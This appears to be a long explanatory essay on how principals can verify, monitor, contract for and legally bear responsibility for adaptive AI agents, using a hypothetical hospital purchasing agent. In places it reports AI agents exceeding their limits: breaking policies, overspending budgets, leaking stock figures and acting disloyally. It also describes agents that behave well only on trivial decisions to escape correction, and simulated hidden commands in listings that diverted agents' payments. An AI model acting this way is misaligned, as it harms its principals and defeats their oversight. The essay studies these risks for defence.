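| Change to the plan | Rules of the form "never do this" | Rules of the form "always do this eventually" |
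|---|---|---|
| Remove an action or narrow the conditions for it | Still hold | Still hold |
| Redirect an action to the same state, or to one that was already a single step away | Still hold | May fail |
| Add an action or open a new route | May fail | May fail |

When several agents each change their own plans, only the guarantee in the top row still holds, and it covers only the rules. If the agent removed "take a request", it would obey both rules while waiting forever.

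For changes without such a guarantee, Gordon wrote faster checks that cover only what the change could have affected. She tested them on three cooperating agents with 45 states each, or 91,125 combined states. The times below are averages over 30 runs, after a change that allowed one more action along an existing route.

| Rule | Full check | Specialised check |
|---|---|---|
| Never do this | 0.2 seconds | 0.000002 seconds |
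| Always do this eventually | 48 minutes | 0.000006 seconds |

The second saving is roughly half-a-billion-fold, but the specialised check for "eventually" rules that achieves it rejects some good plans, though it never passes a bad one. At this size, half of its verdicts were false alarms. Gordon argues that this hardly matters, because an agent could test many alternative changes in far less time than one full check takes. A more general shortcut raised no false alarms but still took 40 minutes.

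### Large networks and small sets of rules

None of this extends directly to a large neural network. Gordon's fast checks require the change to be in one known place in the plan, whereas a round of retraining can alter billions of weights at once. Gordon cites a system with 10¹²⁰ states that engineers checked using techniques for reducing the search, so a large number of states doesn't by itself make checking impossible. But those techniques work only for some systems, and nobody has a comparable method for a network the size of a modern language model. Her plans also leave out probabilities, which anyone checking a language model's random choices would need.

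The rules are also a problem because "pay in advance" is a single labelled action in the table above, whereas a language model could commit the hospital to an advance payment in many different wordings.

Costantini (2020), in *Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents*, doubts that repeated checking is enough, even for agents built from logical rules. Once an agent learns, some of its properties may be difficult or impossible to check fully, either before release or after each learning step. She proposes that the agent also monitor selected conditions while it runs and take countermeasures when one fails. A designer still has to choose those conditions, and Costantini quotes a source that calls this the biggest obstacle to using such monitors.

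More recently, Garrone (2026), in *Verification of Adaptive Agentic Controllers through Finite Rule Revision*, keeps the part that changes small by representing the agent's controller as a finite set of rules. The paper also supplies part of the repair step that Gordon left open. Each diagnosed failure leads to a predefined edit that adds, deletes or reprioritizes a rule. The edited controller must then pass simulations that were not used in the repair.

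Garrone tried this on a simplified stock-control problem with a limited budget, which is close to the hospital's case. No edit fixed the failures caused by a lack of resources. Some other edits helped partially, but the procedure rejected them because they broke a threshold or a safety limit. One edit did work, correcting unstable ordering that had begun when a smoothing rule was removed. The result is modest, but the rejections are useful because they show that the procedure can turn down repairs that look like improvements. The new simulations are only a sample, so unlike an exhaustive search, they can't rule out a rare failure.

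A language model can still be part of such a system if it writes the rules rather than making each decision itself. In *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026), a language model writes lists of rules, and a probabilistic model checker checks them. If a check takes more than 900 seconds, the list counts as unverified. The system freezes the lists before using them, so a new version of the language model can't alter a list that has already passed.

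### Contracts that hold for any weights

The hospital could also check every output of the network instead of the network itself. *SEVerA* (Banerjee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) attaches a contract to each model call. The contract is a condition that a trusted program can test, for example that an order costs less than $5,000 and goes to an approved supplier. If an output fails the test, the system calls the model again. If the model keeps failing, the system uses a fallback that provably meets the contract, which for the hospital might be to pass the request to a buyer.

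Banerjee and colleagues proved that every output that gets through meets its contract, for any input and any weights, so nobody has to repeat the proof after retraining. An agent's notes reach the network as part of its input, so the guarantee should also hold when the agent's memory changes. In a test with an airline's customer-service policies, their agent, which used a fairly small model, never broke the rules and completed 52.6 per cent of its tasks. They cite earlier work in which unconstrained agents broke such policies in 68 to 76 per cent of interactions.

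The guarantee doesn't keep the agent useful. Suppose 30 per cent of its proposed orders break the contract, and the system allows five independent attempts per request. All five fail about once in 400 requests, so staff hardly notice. If a bad update raises the share to 95 per cent, all five fail 77 per cent of the time. The hospital is still safe from forbidden orders, but its buyers have to handle most requests themselves again.

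Contracts also cover only what a program can test. No trusted program can test whether a price is fair, and a contract on orders would not have stopped the swap of gloves for a place in the filter queue.

### Adaptive conformal inference

A contract can't fix some quantities in advance, such as next month's prices, but a statistical guarantee can cover forecasts of them. Suppose the agent forecasts the final cost of each order, and the hospital wants a range around the forecast that contains the true cost 90 per cent of the time. Ordinary *conformal inference* sets the width of the range from past errors. With 99 past forecasts, the hospital sorts the errors from smallest to largest and uses the 90th as its margin. If the data are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined list, so it stays within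 the margin 90 per cent of the time.

Suppliers who adapt make the data non-exchangeable, because this month's errors may be larger than last month's. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, deal with this by adjusting the range after every outcome:

a(next) = a + γ(α − err)

The share of misses the hospital will tolerate is α, here 0.1. The working value a sets the next range, whose margin covers a share 1 − a of past errors. The term err is 1 if the true cost fell outside the range and 0 if it didn't, and γ is the step size. A miss lowers a and widens the next range, while a hit narrows it slightly.

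Gibbs and Candès use a step of 0.005. With a larger step of 0.05, the changes are easier to see:

| Order | Working value a | Share of past errors the margin covers | Outcome | Next value of a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 90% | Miss | 0.055 |
| 2 | 0.055 | 94.5% | Miss | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.010 | 99% | Hit | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.015 | 98.5% | Miss | −0.030 |
| 5 | −0.030 | The range includes every possible cost | Hit | −0.025 |

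After the third miss, a is negative and the range becomes infinitely wide. It stays that way for six orders, until a is back at zero. During those orders, every possible outcome falls within the range, so the hospital's forecasts are never wrong but give it no information.

The same mechanism gives the guarantee. Once a is below 0, the range includes everything, so the next outcome is a hit and a rises. Once a is above 1, the range is empty, so the next outcome is a miss and a falls. The value therefore can't leave the interval from −γ to 1 + γ. Each miss beyond the tolerated share pushes a down, so if a can't go far, such misses can't pile up. Adding up the steps over T forecasts, starting from a₁, gives

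|share of misses − α| ≤ (max(a₁, 1 − a₁) + γ) / (Tγ)

With a step of 0.005 and 200 orders a day, the limit is 90.5 percentage points after one day, which is too loose to be useful, but it falls to 9 points after ten days and 0.9 points after a hundred. The proof makes no assumption about where the data come from, so the limit holds even if suppliers deliberately try to disrupt the forecasts.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on stock prices and on county results from the 2020 US presidential election, arranged from east to west to imitate the order in which counties report. In both tests the adaptive ranges stayed close to 90 per cent coverage, while ranges with a fixed setting sometimes fell well below it, as they did for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The paper shows four stocks on which the fixed setting clearly failed, though it reports good results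 for the adaptive method on all twelve examined.

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this a weaker guarantee than the ordinary one, because it holds only on average over the whole stream of data. If 5 per cent of the hospital's orders are urgent, the forecast could miss on every urgent order and on 5.3 per cent of the rest, and the overall rate would still be 10 per cent. The formula also counts a miss of ten cents and a miss of $2 million equally, so 99 trivial misses and one ruinous one in 1,000 forecasts would meet the target exactly.

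The method also needs the true answer each time. The hospital soon finds out what an order cost, but it may never find out what a rejected supplier would have charged. Gibbs and Candès list delayed outcomes among the open problems.

### Retraining when single mistakes are cheap

In *Low-stakes alignment* (2021), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes a related condition for retraining. He calls a situation low-stakes if a small number of decisions can't matter much, so people care only about average performance over periods longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. Nobody then has to predict distribution shift. When circumstances change, the system makes some mistakes, people score them, and retraining corrects the behaviour before the losses add up to much. People still have to score the decisions well.

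Suppose the hospital retrains its agent every week, and suppliers discover a trick that costs the hospital $20 on one order in a hundred. The agent makes 1,400 purchases a week, so the trick costs $280 before the next retraining. But if a trick leads the agent to sign a single $2 million contract, retraining comes too late to prevent any of the loss.

One objection is that small losses from individual mistakes can add up. If 1,000 hospitals run copies of the agent, every copy can fall for the same trick in the same week, for a total loss of $280,000. A mistake can also change what the agent does next. In Shao and colleagues' customer-service experiment, for example, the unjustified refund cost far more than the amount refunded.

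Retraining also corrects only the mistakes that somebody notices and scores as mistakes. The customer rated that refund highly, so retraining on such ratings would have reinforced the behaviour. An agent that could tell important decisions from trivial ones would be even harder to correct. It might behave well on thousands of glove orders and badly on the one contract that mattered, and the glove orders would contain no mistakes for retraining to correct.

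Christiano presents the low-stakes case as a simpler part of the alignment problem and does not claim that the real world is low-stakes. But a principal can lower the stakes of individual decisions with a spending limit, a right to cancel within two days and a human signature on long contracts. The hospital then has to identify correctly which decisions are irreversible, and it would probably not have thought of losing a place in a queue.

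### Approving changes before they happen

Regulators of medical devices have a similar problem with software that its maker wants to keep improving. In the United States, a significant change to a device normally needs a new review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Since December 2022, the law has allowed the FDA to approve a *predetermined change control plan* together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a further submission, as long as it follows the plan. The FDA's guidance on such plans for AI software, which it finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, asks for three parts:

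- a description of the planned modifications
- a protocol for developing and testing them, which covers the data, the retraining, the standards a new version must meet and the way the update reaches users
- an assessment of the benefits and risks, including how the modifications might affect each other

A plan for software that sounds an alarm when an infusion pump fails might let the manufacturer retrain the software on recent alarms every three months. The manufacturer could release a new version only if it detected at least 98 per cent of the failures in a reserved test set and raised no more false alarms than the old version. The plan sets the performance a new version must reach whatever data it was trained on, so nobody has to forecast that data.

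Such a test becomes less reliable with repeated use. If a manufacturer tries 20 bad versions, each with a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will pass. The protocol must therefore limit how often the manufacturer may use the same test set, or require new data.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has a comparable rule for systems it classes as high-risk. These need an assessment before they go on the market and a new one after any "substantial modification". Under Article 43, changes to a system that continues to learn after release, and to its performance, don't count as substantial if the provider determined them at the time of the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. Article 15 also requires providers to reduce, as far as possible, the risk that such a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs, the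 kind of feedback loop that performative prediction describes.

These duties do not yet apply. They were due to apply from August 2026 for high-risk uses such as recruitment, and from August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

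Probably neither regime would cover the hospital's purchasing agent. It isn't a medical device, and the Act's list of high-risk uses includes triaging emergency patients but not buying gloves. The hospital could still write a change plan into its contract with the vendor.

### Whether an open-ended agent's changes can be listed

The FDA recommends that a plan contain only a limited number of specific modifications that the manufacturer can verify. Quarterly retraining fits that description. An agent that writes a note after each of 200 purchases a day makes 73,000 small changes to itself in a year, and nobody can describe each one in advance. A clause stating that "the agent will learn from experience" would cover them all, but Article 43 requires changes to be determined in advance, and it is hard to see how such a clause does that.

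The hospital could list kinds of change instead, and treat each kind according to how much it might affect:

| Kind of change | What the plan might provide |
|---|---|
| A price or delivery date recorded in a fixed field | Takes effect immediately |
| A free-text note | Takes effect immediately, but orders that rely on it have a lower spending limit |
| A saved tool or procedure | Runs on a copy of the ordering system until it has passed a set of tests |
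| New weights | The vendor replays last year's requests, and the hospital keeps the old version in case it needs to go back |
| A new power, such as leasing or barter | Needs a new approval |

This resembles Gordon's classification of changes, but without her proofs. She could show that removing an action preserves every rule because she knew exactly what an action was in her plans, whereas nobody can show that a certain kind of note is harmless. In Shao and colleagues' coding experiment, the reorganised procedure made the agent far less likely to refuse harmful requests, although a change plan might well have listed it as a minor improvement.

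The hospital could test the agent after every change whose type is uncertain. These tests would have to be quick enough to run daily, and they would have all the limits of tests before release. Or it could replace free-text notes with fixed fields, whose effects are much easier to check. The agent could then record that a delivery came four days late, but not that a supplier closes every August, unless somebody had included a field for closures.

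## What can principals know about the terms their agents accept?

In March, the hospital's agent buys two infusion pumps from an approved supplier for $4,600, which is $300 less than the next best offer. The supplier's agent attaches nine pages of terms, and the hospital's agent accepts them. Clause 14, an indemnity, requires the hospital to cover the supplier's losses from any claim arising from the pumps, without limit, even if the supplier built them badly. The supplier's agent drafted the clause itself, so no person on either side has read it.

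The ordering program allows the purchase because the supplier is on the approved list and the price is below $5,000. If a faulty pump gives a patient an overdose and a court awards the patient $3 million, the clause could cost the hospital about 650 times the price of the pumps.

### Contracts that nobody reviewed

The hospital can't escape the clause just by showing that nobody read it. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act is a 1999 model statute that nearly every American state has enacted. Under Ohio's version, which the legal database Trellis reproduces, the "electronic agents" of two parties can form a contract even if no individual knew what they did or reviewed the resulting terms. An electronic agent can also form a contract with a person, such as someone who clicks a button knowing it will complete a purchase.

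The statute leaves the terms to the ordinary law that governs the contract, so this rule doesn't make every clause enforceable. The hospital could still argue that it made a mistake or that the clause is grossly unfair.

UNCITRAL, the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024. It covers any computer system that can act without a person's review, including systems that do not always respond to the same input in the same way. Like Ohio's statute, it doesn't let anyone reject a contract solely because no person reviewed it. Article 7 then deals with *attribution*, the question of whose act the acceptance was:

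- If the parties have agreed on a procedure for attribution, that procedure applies.
- Otherwise, the act belongs to the person who uses the system for that purpose.
- An unexpected outcome is not enough on its own to defeat attribution.
- Other law determines what follows from attribution, such as who has to pay.

The hospital and the supplier did not agree on a procedure, so the acceptance counts as the hospital's. UNCITRAL's guide to the law (2025) lists facts that help identify the user, such as who deployed the system, who controls its settings and who benefits from the act. These point to the hospital even if the vendor runs the agent on its own servers. The hospital doesn't have to know about the individual steps its agent took.

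### When the other side may not rely on a surprise

Article 8 of the Model Law is optional, and a state can enact the rest without it. It prevents the other side from relying on an automated act if both of these conditions hold:

1. The party whose system acted could not reasonably have expected the act.
2. The other side knew, or should have known, that this party did not expect it.

The parties can agree to exclude this rule. Where it applies, it can defeat a single term or a whole contract, according to UNCITRAL. The hospital might therefore keep the pumps and avoid the indemnity.

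The first condition depends on what the hospital could reasonably have expected when its agent accepted, given the type of transaction, the customs of the trade and its past dealings with the supplier. Anyone who lets software accept standard terms should expect some indemnities, such as one for injuries that hospital staff cause by misusing a pump. An unlimited indemnity for defects in the supplier's own products is much more unusual. The second condition depends on the supplier, which knows the trade and might be expected to realise that no hospital would knowingly agree to this. But the supplier could answer that other hospitals' agents accepted the clause and nobody complained.

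The table shows how both conditions apply to several versions of the purchase and to the earlier offer of gloves in exchange for the hospital's place in a queue for ventilator filters. A court could disagree with any of these readings.

| What the agent accepted | Could the hospital have expected it? | Should the other side have known that it didn't? | Likely result under article 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
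| An indemnity for misuse by hospital staff | Yes | Makes no difference | The clause stands |
| Clause 14, in a first order | Probably not | Disputed | Uncertain |
| Clause 14, after staff had signed an earlier contract containing it | Yes | Makes no difference | The clause stands |
| Clause 14, from a supplier that knew buyers' agents overlook attachments | Probably not | Yes | The supplier can't rely on the clause |
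| The swap of gloves for a place in the queue | Probably not, because the hospital had authorised only purchases | Probably, because the other side is also a hospital | The other hospital can't hold it to the swap |

Under the first condition, the hospital could hardly call the acceptance unexpected if its own tests had shown that its agent accepts any clause in an attachment. But it would gain little by not testing, because the condition concerns what it could reasonably have expected, and information available to it about the system may count. UNCITRAL acknowledges that a user may not readily understand such information.

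The UN General Assembly recommended the model law to all states in December 2024, but it binds nobody until a state enacts it. In the May 2026 draft of *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)*, Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) expected legislation to take time and offered contract terms for businesses that don't want to wait. The hospital therefore can't assume that the law governing its purchases contains article 8. Without it, the hospital would have to rely on older rules, such as the law of mistake.

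### Quoine v B2C2

Courts have already had to apply the law of mistake to contracts between programs. The leading example is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a platform for trading cryptocurrencies and also placed most of the orders that kept its market active. B2C2 traded there with its own software. On 19 April 2017, B2C2 sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market price, through the following steps:

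1. On 13 April, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to make a related change to the program that placed its own orders. That program could no longer read prices from other exchanges, so it stopped placing new orders for ether against bitcoin.
2. Over six days, the list of available orders shrank until it was almost empty.
3. The platform calculated from this thin list that two customers who had borrowed ether might be unable to repay it. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price on offer.
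4. B2C2's software needed some price to work from even if the list was empty. Its programmer, Maxime Boonen, had set this fallback at 10 bitcoin per ether, while the market price was about 0.04.
5. B2C2's offers at that price became the cheapest available, and the platform accepted them in 13 trades.

The two customers paid about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether, worth about 12 bitcoin at the market price. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, although its terms described filled orders as irreversible, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the trades were invalid because the customers had been mistaken about the price and B2C2 had taken advantage of their mistake.

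That argument made the outcome depend on what B2C2 knew, although no person at B2C2 had made the trades. The trial judge looked at Boonen's state of mind when he wrote the program. The judge accepted that Boonen had seen no real possibility of anyone trading at the fallback price and had chosen it mainly to keep the software running. He called the choice opportunistic but not sinister.

The majority on appeal also looked at the programmer's knowledge, but over a longer period, from the writing of the program until the contract was formed. WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal Clarifies Application of Unilateral Mistake in Algorithmic Trading* describes this as a departure from the trial judge's approach. A programmer who wrote harmless software could therefore lose the contract if they later realised that the other side was mistaken and let the software run to profit from the mistake.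 Boonen learned of the fault only after the trades, so the contracts stood.

As another reason for this result, the majority held that the customers had been wrong about how the platform would work, not about a term of the contracts (Cheong and Zou, 2025, *Resolving Wrongs in Algorithmic Contracting*).

Jonathan Mance, one of the five judges, dissented. He asked what an honest and reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have understood. In his view, such a trader would have recognised at once that a computer system had broken down. He would have allowed the cancellation, which he thought could be done without harming B2C2 or anyone else.

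### Whose knowledge counts when the agent has learned

The Singapore Court of Appeal stressed that B2C2's software was deterministic, meaning it always produced the same output from the same input. That definition would also cover a language model with its random choices switched off, if its stored notes count as part of the input. Boonen's personal choice of the number 10 mattered more in the case, because a court could ask him why he chose it and he could explain.

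Nobody made a comparable choice about clause 14. Suppose the supplier's staff told their agent to reduce the company's legal exposure. In January, the agent noted that buyers' agents rarely object to anything in an attachment, and it has put its harshest clauses there ever since. The company that trained the underlying model has never heard of these pumps. If a court looked for a programmer who foresaw the hospital's mistake, it would find none. The hospital would probably lose, even though the supplier's agent had been exploiting such mistakes for weeks. Extending the period up to the date of the contract doesn't help if nobody was watching the agent.

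A court could instead ask what the supplier knew. Cheong and Zou cite Harsimar Dhanoa's criticism that the judges separated the programmer from the trader too sharply and should have focused on the contracting party. This seems right for an agent that a vendor sells to hundreds of companies. The supplier chose the agent and could have read its notes, so a court might hold that the supplier should have known about the tactic.

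Mance's test also removes the need to look for a programmer. It worked well in his case because a price 250 times the market rate is almost certainly an error. A harsh indemnity is less clearly an error, because businesses sometimes accept one in return for a lower price. A reasonable supplier that didn't know how buyers' agents treat attachments might conclude that the hospital had accepted the risk in exchange for its $300 saving.

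The majority thought that existing law could deal with deterministic programs, but accepted that a more fundamental redesign of the law might one day need legislation. Legal scholars have proposed several ways to deal with programs that learn.

### Who should bear the risk of unread terms

The simplest rule would make whoever deploys an agent responsible for everything it accepts. Suppliers would not have to guess what a hospital expects, and hospitals would have a strong reason to control their agents. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin have argued that AI programs have no intentions, so the law should hold the people and companies behind them to objective standards, such as reasonable care or strict liability. But a completely strict rule would reward suppliers for discovering which clauses a hospital's agent overlooks. Cheong and Zou describe a proposal by Vincent Ooi, which is close to article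 8, as a possible middle ground. It leaves the risk with the deployer unless it would be unreasonable for the other side to exploit an obvious mistake.

Samir Chopra and Laurence White would instead apply the law of agency, which already covers human representatives. A representative binds the principal when acting within the authority the principal gave, or appeared to give. The hospital could tell every supplier that its agent may agree on prices and delivery dates but not on indemnities. A supplier that received this notice could hardly rely on clause 14. But the hospital has to think of indemnities in advance, or use a broad limit such as "ordinary purchases", whose meaning the two sides may dispute.

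Jeannie Paterson and Elise Bant object that machine-learning systems don't make autonomous decisions in the sense agency law requires. They also warn that calling a program an agent could wrongly shield a business from liability for unexpected outcomes. If a hospital could reject every bad deal as unauthorised and keep the good ones, suppliers would soon refuse to deal with its agent.

Cheong and Zou look to *unconscionability*, a doctrine that lets courts refuse to enforce a bargain if one party took unfair advantage of another. They think courts would have to reshape the traditional versions in Australia, England and Singapore, and they see more promise in two statutes:

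- In the United States, section 2-302 of the Uniform Commercial Code allows courts to weigh how a contract came about against how harsh it is. On this sliding scale, a very harsh term needs less evidence of an unfair process. Clause 14 is unlimited and covers the supplier's own faults, so its place in an attachment might be enough.
- Australian consumer law allows a court to examine a "system of conduct". A court could look at the supplier's dealings with 400 hospitals together, without having to find a person who intended to cheat this one.

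The Australian approach suits learning agents particularly well, because a tactic may be visible only across many deals. But unconscionability is a vague standard, and a hospital with its own lawyers is not an obvious victim. The hospital would also find out only after a lawsuit whether the clause binds it, so the doctrine can correct an unfair result but does little to help the hospital predict one.

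### Agreeing in advance on what counts as unexpected

The hospital and its supplier can reduce this uncertainty by contract. The European Law Institute (ELI), an association of legal scholars and practitioners, is developing model terms with UNCITRAL. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner wrote the current draft, which the institute has not yet approved. The draft gives businesses a choice of three definitions of an "unexpected outcome":

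| An outcome is unexpected if it ... | Does clause 14 qualify? |
|---|---|
| falls outside the parameters or purposes set out in the contract | Only if the contract limited what the agents may agree to, for example by excluding indemnities |
| was not reasonable for the parties to expect | Probably, but the supplier may dispute it |
| deviates from the parameters or objectives that the user set | Probably not, because the hospital's instructions covered only price, spending and suppliers |

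The hospital can use rules or standards to govern the terms its agent accepts, just as it can when writing the agent's instructions. Only the standard of reasonable expectation can cover a clause that nobody imagined.

The draft also gives several options for what happens next. In the simplest, the user of the system doesn't bear the legal effects of an unexpected outcome. In another, the user may object and both sides review the act together. Under a stricter option, a user who doesn't give prompt notice loses the right to object. The hospital could lose its right this way, because if nobody reads clause 14 until a patient is hurt two years later, notice will come too late.

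Another of the draft's terms could cause problems when an agent changes. The parties can list the systems that each may use, and one option makes a party that uses an unlisted system responsible for its acts and requires that party to compensate the other for resulting losses. An optional addition prevents the party from arguing in its defence that the outcome was unexpected. If the list named the hospital's agent by version, an automatic update by the vendor might make the hospital liable under this option.

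### Whether people notice a worse bargain

All these rules are more useful to a principal who discovers a bad term early. In December 2025, Anthropic had AI agents trade its employees' belongings and then asked the employees what they thought of the results (*Project Deal*, 2026). Claude interviewed 69 volunteers for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each had a budget of $100. Agents based on Claude then posted offers, bargained in ordinary language, and closed deals without consulting anyone.

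Anthropic ran four copies of this market at once. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then its most capable model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller, weaker model. Participants learned only after the survey which market was real and how the markets differed. The real one used only Opus and produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

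| Measure | Result for Opus compared with Haiku |
|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | About 2 more |
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher |
| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower |
| Fairness of deals, where 4 is the midpoint of a 7-point scale | 4.05 compared with 4.06 |
| Satisfaction with deals, on a 7-point scale | 0.2 points higher, which could be due to chance |

The average price was about $20, so a weaker agent cost its user 12 or 13 per cent on a typical item. In one case, an Opus agent sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38. Yet people rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost the same.

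The survey showed participants their results from all four markets, so they had more to compare than a principal normally would. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. Anthropic says that people with the weaker model didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. The ranking alone is weak support for this. At least 20 of the 28 would have had to prefer Opus for the difference to be statistically significant, so the survey could easily have missed a moderate preference. The fairness ratings are stronger evidence that any such preference was small.

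Telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference to sale prices. Sellers who gave such instructions got about $6 more per item, but they had also asked for higher prices from the start. After Anthropic adjusted for this, the difference fell to about $1, which could have been due to chance. The choice of model matters more, though a hospital manager might believe that firm instructions protect the hospital.

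The volunteers were colleagues trading snowboards and ping-pong balls in a friendly market, and Anthropic calls the study a pilot. A hospital has professional buyers and price records, so it would probably notice if it paid 12 per cent more for gloves, but it has no reference price for an indemnity. The cost of clause 14 depends on how likely an accident is, and the hospital will see no sign of that cost in most years.

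### What the agent never compared

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, studied larger markets without real people. The researchers, mostly at Microsoft, simulated up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, such as Mexican restaurants. An agent represented each of them. A customer might want certain dishes and outdoor seating, and the researchers scored each purchase as

utility = value × fit − price

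Fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. The researchers set the value of a satisfied request at twice the average price of the items. If a customer requires outdoor seating and values a suitable meal at $40, buying one for $18 scores 22, while spending $18 at a restaurant without outdoor seating scores −18.

When the researchers gave customers' agents the three best-matching businesses, the customers' total utility came close to the maximum with GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash. With an ordinary search, total utility fell as the list of results grew from three businesses to 100. It fell by 4.3 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning) and 65.4 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many the search returned.

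The agents also tended strongly to accept whichever proposal arrived first, doing so between 60 and 100 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the market. In the most balanced case, when GPT-4.1 hired contractors, it accepted the first proposal 60 per cent of the time and the third 13.3 per cent. Accepting the first of several equally good proposals does no harm, but an agent can't check that they are equally good unless it waits for the others. Bansal and colleagues warn that businesses could gain more from faster replies than from better products.

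If the hospital's agent always accepted the first adequate offer, a bad deal would be hard to detect afterwards. The agent's records would show a suitable product at an acceptable price and no rejected alternatives, so staff who checked them would see nothing wrong. To find out what the agent missed, they would have to ask other suppliers for quotes.

Some businesses in the simulation also put false claims or hidden commands in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of them, but when the agents ran on GPT-4o or two smaller models, hidden commands often diverted every payment to the dishonest business. This is a reason to ask a vendor which model an agent uses, though newer models have replaced all four.

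In the simulated markets, neither the agents nor the businesses learned from earlier deals. Businesses that learned about the agents' preference for early offers would presumably exploit it, so the results may understate the problem for an adaptive agent. The score counted only products, amenities and price, so an agent could get a perfect score even after accepting a ruinous indemnity clause.

A principal whose agent meets a target price may still not know whether the agent got a good deal. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) describes simulated bargaining over a house, in which one buyer had a target of $225,000, a limit of $235,000 and no other house to consider. GPT-4o-mini consistently settled at about $225,000, whichever side had the stronger position. A buyer in a strong position might therefore meet the target without realising that a better agent could have negotiated a lower price. Overspending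 is easier to detect. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), which simulates bargaining between consumers' and merchants' agents, some buyers' agents ignored the budget and completed purchases that the user couldn't afford, a failure the user would discover from a bank statement.

### Reading the terms once

The terms an agent accepts are easier to investigate than its reasoning because they are written down and staff can read them, but the number of contracts makes this difficult. At 200 orders a day and ten minutes per contract, reading them all would take about 33 hours of staff time a day.

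Staff could read a random sample of contracts instead. If 300 sampled contracts contained no dangerous clause, staff could use the 3/n bound to conclude that at most about 1 per cent of all contracts do. But the agent makes 73,000 purchases a year, so up to 730 dangerous contracts could remain, and suppliers may change their terms after the sample is taken. A language model could read every contract and flag unusual clauses, but someone would have to measure how often it misses them.

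The hospital could also have its lawyers, instead of the agent, negotiate the terms in one framework agreement with each approved supplier. The agreement would govern all later orders and provide that no message between the agents can alter it. The agents would then bargain only over products, quantities, prices and delivery dates. With 60 suppliers and five hours for each agreement, the lawyers would need 300 hours, about as long as it would take to read nine days' orders. The ordering program could reject any order with other terms.

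A rule that excludes every new term would have stopped clause 14, even if nobody had thought of indemnities from buyer to supplier. But it would also exclude useful terms, so the agent could no longer accept a longer warranty for $20 more, or buy from a new supplier in a shortage before the lawyers had finished their work.

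## What can principals know about how their agents behave?

Suppose the hospital's lawyers have signed a framework agreement with every supplier, so the hospital knows the terms of each order. It may still not know how its agent gets the orders filled. In May, the agent begins telling suppliers how many days of gloves the hospital has left, because suppliers who know this reply faster. The gloves arrive on time at a fair price, and the invoices look the same as in April.

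### Hidden information and hidden action

Economists who study delegation distinguish two things a principal may not know. *Hidden information* is what the agent is like or what it knows, and *hidden action* is what the agent does while nobody is watching. The hospital faces hidden information when it has to choose between two vendors' agents and can't tell which is more discreet. It faces hidden action when the agent it bought reveals stock levels in messages that no person reads.

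In 1970, the economist George Akerlof showed that hidden information can drive good products out of a market. Suppose half the purchasing agents on sale are worth $100,000 a year to a hospital and the other half are worth $20,000. A hospital that can't tell them apart will pay at most the average, $60,000. If a good agent costs its vendor $70,000 a year to supply, that vendor leaves the market and only the poor agents remain. Economists call this adverse selection. Hidden action causes a different problem, called moral hazard, as when an employee on a fixed wage works less when the manager is away.

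An adaptive agent's hidden actions can lead to hidden information, so a principal who doesn't observe what the agent does gradually loses track of what it is like. For example, the message about gloves is a hidden action in May. If the agent then saves a note that suppliers respond well to stock figures, that note is hidden information from June onwards.

### How far the comparison with employees holds

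Kolt uses the economics and law of human agents mainly to diagnose problems, and the comparison works well for that. An employer knows less than a job candidate about the candidate's abilities, and a company that buys a general-purpose AI assistant may have as much trouble finding out whether it can do a specialised task. Checking the work afterwards is no easier if the goal is hard to measure, as when a hospital wants an assistant to be discreet but has no way to score discretion.

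American common law requires human agents to tell their principals about facts the principals would want to know. A human buyer who had started to share stock figures would have to mention it. Kolt would like AI agents to disclose such facts too, but points out that this requires determining what an AI agent "knows", which is an open scientific question. The purchasing agent's memory might contain the note about stock figures without the agent treating it as worth reporting.

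An AI agent can also be disloyal to its user. Unlike most dishonest employees, it can do this without any self-interest, for example by passing confidential information to a company that uses it to train new models. Users may not know that the company behind an agent has an interest in obtaining that information. Kolt suggests adapting a rule from privacy scholarship, under which people would presume an agent disloyal unless it could explain how its actions served the user.

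Employers usually rely on pay, supervision and the threat of dismissal, but these work poorly on AI agents. The legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey observe that a machine maximises whatever people program it to maximise, which may not include money. Matthew Oliver, whom Kolt also cites, adds that a program with its own money to protect would have the conflict of interest that agency law tries to prevent. Many failures also come from a lack of competence, which a bonus would not fix. Supervision is difficult because the agent works fast and the supervisor has to judge a system that the hospital chose for being better at the job. A second AI agent could keep up with the first, but it might share its weaknesses.

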